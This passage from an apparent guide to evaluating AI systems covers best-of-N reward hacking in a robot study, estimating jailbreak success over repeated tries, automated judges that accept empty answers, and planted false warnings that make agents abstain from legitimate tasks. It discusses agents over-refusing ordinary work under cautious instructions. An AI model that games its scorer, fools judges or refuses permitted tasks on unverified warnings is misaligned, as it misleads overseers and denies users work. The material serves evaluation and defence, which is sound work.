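| Quality is still improving at the largest λ | The penalty is too small | Raise λ |
| Every positive λ lowers quality | The risk estimate doesn't track the scorer's errors, or the scorer makes few | Replace the estimate, or set λ to zero |
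| The mean is good but the worst 5% is bad | Rare, severe failures | Cap the risk, or rank by CVaR |
| Selective risk exceeds its target on ordinary inputs | The threshold suits a different N or λ | Recalibrate on selected outputs |
| A stricter threshold lowers the answer rate but not selective risk | The confidence score doesn't separate right from wrong | Replace the confidence score |
| People rate the outputs much lower than the judge does | The judge and the scorer share errors | Use a different judge, and retrain the scorer |
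| Results are poor only on unfamiliar inputs | The calibration data don't cover them | Label examples and recalibrate, or abstain on them |
| An attacker obtains bad outputs with high scores | The scorer has exploitable errors | Retrain it on the successful attacks, and limit attempts |
| An attacker makes the system abstain on legitimate tasks | The system trusts unverified warnings | Check warnings against reliable records |

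After any change to N or λ, the builder has to recalibrate the threshold, and the tester needs fresh inputs.

An experiment with simulated robots shows how to tell some of these causes apart. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. At each decision, the model proposed up to 75 actions, and a simulator scored each one for safety and progress. The researchers deliberately introduced errors into this simulator, then rescored the selected actions with an accurate simulator. When the robot had to put down a frying pan, raising the number of proposed actions from 5 to 75 increased the flawed simulator's score from 0.12 to 0.20, while the accurate score fell from 0.004 to −0.001.

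If a rule selects an unsafe action even though the scorer predicted the violation, the safety penalty is too small. If the scorer didn't predict the violation, a larger penalty won't help, and the rule needs a better scorer or less selection pressure. Khattar and colleagues tested a rule that could select only actions predicted to be safe, and the number of decisions in which it chose an unsafe one still rose from 95 at N = 5 to 161 at N = 75.

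Averages can hide such failures. Over all 60 tasks, the share that the robot completed safely rose from 43.8 percent at N = 1 to 47.0 percent at N = 75, even with the flawed simulators. But in the hardest group of tasks near people, with one type of error, that share fell from 82 percent at N = 30 to 70 percent at N = 75, and violations rose from 10 to 18 percent. Each figure for this group comes from only 50 runs, and the paper highlights the group because the effect was strong there. A tester who searches many groups for declines will find some by chance, and so should check any decline with new runs.

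A repair also needs testing on every task. Changing the weights on safety and progress raised safe completion in that group to 86 percent at N = 75. But across 57 tasks not used to fit the weights, the change hardly affected results for the same type of error and worsened them for another.

### Comparing two systems

Suppose system A answers 95 percent of inputs with a selective risk of 6 percent, and system B answers 70 percent with a selective risk of 2 percent.

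| Per 1,000 inputs | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 893 | 686 |
| Wrong | 57 | 14 |
| Abstained | 50 | 300 |

If a correct answer earns 1 point and an error loses c points, A scores 893 − 57c and B scores 686 − 14c. A scores higher when c is below 207/43, or about 4.8. If A answers everything that B does, 83 percent of its 250 additional answers are correct, and they are worth giving only when c is below that threshold. When c is above 49, both systems score worse than one that always abstains.

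With 1,000 test inputs, a 95 percent interval for the error rate among the additional answers runs from 13 to 22 percent, so the true crossover could be anywhere from about 3.5 to 7.

A system can also have a higher mean score than another but do worse on its worst inputs. At c = 4, A averages 0.67 points per input and B averages 0.63. A's worst 50 inputs out of 1,000 are all errors, averaging −4, while B's are 14 errors and 36 abstentions, averaging −1.1. A builder who wants to avoid bad outcomes may therefore prefer B. A's average over its worst 5 percent of inputs would stay at −4 even if its errors doubled, so the tester also needs to report selective risk.

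### Repeated attempts

If a system fails once in 1,000 tries on average, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 independent tries is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or 63 percent. An attacker can automate that many tries, but a tester may be unable to run that many for every prompt.

Applying this formula to the average failure rate overstates the danger when prompts differ. If 1 percent of prompts fail a tenth of the time and the rest never do, the average is 0.1 percent, but at most 1 percent of prompts will ever fail. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) notes the same bias when success rates are averaged. Applying the formula to each prompt's observed rate tends to understate the danger. A prompt that fails once in 1,000 tries has a 90 percent chance of not failing in 100 tries, and the formula would then put its chance of ever failing at zero.

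Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, propose a method called SABER that models the variation between prompts. Here N is the number of times an attacker tries each harmful request. SABER assumes that the requests' success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β, and that tries on the same request are independent. The tester tries each request n times, fits the curve to the counts, and predicts

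share broken within N tries = 1 − (1 − share broken within n tries) · (n/N)^α.

For example, if 30 percent of requests resist 100 tries and α is 0.5, then about 9.5 percent should resist 1,000 tries. With a larger α, risk grows faster as tries increase, although one passage in the paper states the reverse.

The test used 159 harmful requests, three attacks, two models (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-4.1-mini) and two automated judges. With 100 tries per request, SABER predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the formula applied to each request's observed rate. The paper's introduction gives SABER's average error as 1.25, but its table of results supports 1.66. SABER's largest error was 6.05 points. Two of its 12 predictions were too high and nine were too low, which is the more dangerous direction for a safety test because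 it understates the risk.

All the true rates at 1,000 tries were above 72 percent, so the test doesn't show how well SABER works for a system that rarely fails. If only 1 percent of requests succeed, an error of 1.66 points is larger than the rate. The beta assumption passed a statistical check in nine of the 12 combinations. The assumption also implies that every request eventually succeeds, though Feng and colleagues describe an extension for requests that never succeed.

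*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) shows why such forecasts depend on their assumptions. Counts from n tries per prompt determine success rates only up to n tries, because different distributions of difficulty usually fit the same counts but give different rates beyond n. The paper uses public data with 10,000 attempts on each math or coding problem. For Llama-3-70B on MATH, 16 attempts per problem were consistent with 0.003 to 7.6 percent of problems remaining unsolved after 1,000 attempts. The actual figure was 3.1 percent. With 64 attempts per problem, the range narrowed to 3.08 to 3.19 percent.

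On GSM8K, a beta-based forecast understated the unsolved share by a factor of more than 85, probably because the data contained one very hard problem among many easy ones. In a test of attacks, the same mistake would overstate the risk.

The two papers support different ways of dividing a limited number of tries among prompts. In a simulation with 10,000 tries in total, Feng and colleagues got the steadiest estimate of α from about ten tries on each of 1,000 prompts. Singh and Singh show that extra prompts cannot replace extra tries per prompt. Using only ten tries per prompt relies on the beta assumption, so a tester who doubts that assumption should try each prompt more often.

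Singh and Singh also give a bound that doesn't need the beta assumption. If a share S of prompts resists n tries, the share that resists a larger number N lies between S^(N/n) and S. When 99 percent of prompts resist 100 tries, between 1 and 9.6 percent will fail within 1,000 tries, before allowing for sampling error. A report should give measured rates, bounds and model-based forecasts separately.

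*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) uses between one and 100 tries per prompt to forecast success rates for up to 1,000 tries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) instead predicts how often rare failures will appear as the number of different queries grows, for deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test. It assumes that future queries resemble the test queries, but an attacker's queries may not.

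### When the judge is wrong

False alarms accumulate over repeated tries just as failures do. If a judge wrongly flags 0.1 percent of safe responses, a perfectly safe system has a 63 percent chance of appearing to fail at least once in 1,000 tries.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used human labels to check this problem. An automated judge flagged responses from five kinds of attack on four open models as harmful, and people labelled 6,642 of the flagged responses. By the paper's counts, they found only 1,437 of these, or 22 percent, to be harmful, though its text reverses the percentages. Four other automated judges did only slightly better than chance on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. In one comparison, an attack based on repeated sampling seemed the most successful, but it was the least successful after a correction for false alarms.

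The near-chance accuracy applies to responses that had already misled one judge or were harmful, which are harder to classify than typical ones. The study also had no labels for responses the first judge passed, so it could not measure how many harmful ones that judge missed. A tester should therefore have people read samples of both flagged and unflagged responses.

Using several judges did not solve the problem, because they were sometimes nearly unanimous and wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends multiplying the reported failure rate by the share of flagged responses that are harmful. For example, a reported rate of 40 percent becomes 8.8 percent if that share is 22 percent. The share varies with the attack and the model, so the tester has to measure it for each combination. The paper also recommends collecting several flagged responses before concluding that an attack worked. If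 the share is 22 percent and errors are independent, 13 flagged responses give a 95 percent chance that at least one is harmful.

Attackers can also mislead a scorer. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that many strong model judges accepted answers with no real content, even when they had a reference solution. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, reports false-positive rates as high as 80 to 90 percent for such answers. It also reports that larger models can be more vulnerable because they tend to solve the question themselves instead of assessing the answer. If a system uses a judge like this as its scorer, generating more candidates gives an empty answer more chances to be selected.

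Retraining helps against known weaknesses. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) reports that training a judge on adversarial examples reduced false positives on math answers by an average of 94 percent across ten runs. The tester should still look for new weaknesses afterwards. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025), a broad test of model judges, acknowledges that it did not include attackers who know the defence. A judge that does well on that test could still fail against such an attacker.

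### Forcing a system to abstain

An attacker may want the system to do nothing. Xiao (2026), in *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, placed false warnings in documents and other unverified material that software agents read during legitimate tasks. The tasks came from AgentAbstain, a benchmark that tests whether agents refrain from acting when they should. The warning could reach the agent in 51 of the 63 suitable tasks. Each agent did every task with and without the warning, both under its usual instructions and with added instructions to put caution first.

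The table gives the percentage of the 51 tasks that an agent completed without the false warning but not with it. The last column gives the percentage completed without the warning. Each cell shows the result with the usual instructions, then with the cautious ones.

| Model | Needless abstention | Completed without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8, then 86.3 | 96, then 96 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.6, then 64.7 | 98, then 90 |
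| GPT-5.4 | 27.5, then 41.2 | 88, then 71 |

The number of tasks Gemini lost rose from 5 to 44. Without false warnings, Gemini completed 96 percent of tasks both with and without the cautious instructions, so testing only that case would have shown no disadvantage from the instructions. GPT-5.4 completed fewer tasks under the cautious instructions even without an attack.

The cautious instructions told the agent to stop and ask the user if it found any sign of a warning or restriction, so the large effect is not surprising. Milder wording might cause less abstention. In this comparison, each agent did each task only once per condition, and GPT-5.4 judged the responses, including its own. The benchmark also counts stopping to ask for confirmation as a failure, although in practice this might cause only a short delay.

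More caution did not reliably mean better recognition of real risks. In seven document tasks with a real legal restriction, DeepSeek always abstained when the text used explicit warning language and never abstained when the text stated only the facts. This difference did not appear in a second set of seven tasks about publishing.

Xiao also tested instructions that told agents to check a warning against reliable records or the content itself before abstaining. On 15 document tasks with false warnings, Gemini's completion rate rose from 13 percent under the cautious instructions to 100 percent, DeepSeek's from 27 to 100 and GPT-5.4's from 33 to 73. On the publishing tasks, GPT-5.4's rate rose only from 31 to 38 percent. The experiment labeled the source of each piece of information accurately, and a real system might not have such labels. The agents also sometimes disclosed confidential information,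 so a tester has to check that restoring completion doesn't weaken protection against real risks.

Selective risk cannot reveal this attack, because tasks that the agent refuses don't count as errors. Theoretical guarantees that don't penalize abstention on hostile inputs also fail to cover this attack when an attacker puts a warning inside an honest user's task. A tester should report the answer rate on legitimate tasks separately, with and without an attack.

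The tester can also subtract a penalty a from the overall score for each abstention, which moves the crossover between A and B to c = 4.8 + 5.8a. If this penalty is half the reward for a correct answer, A remains better until the penalty for an error reaches about 7.7 points. This figure assumes ordinary inputs. An attacker who can trigger abstentions at will could make either system useless for the tasks that matter most.
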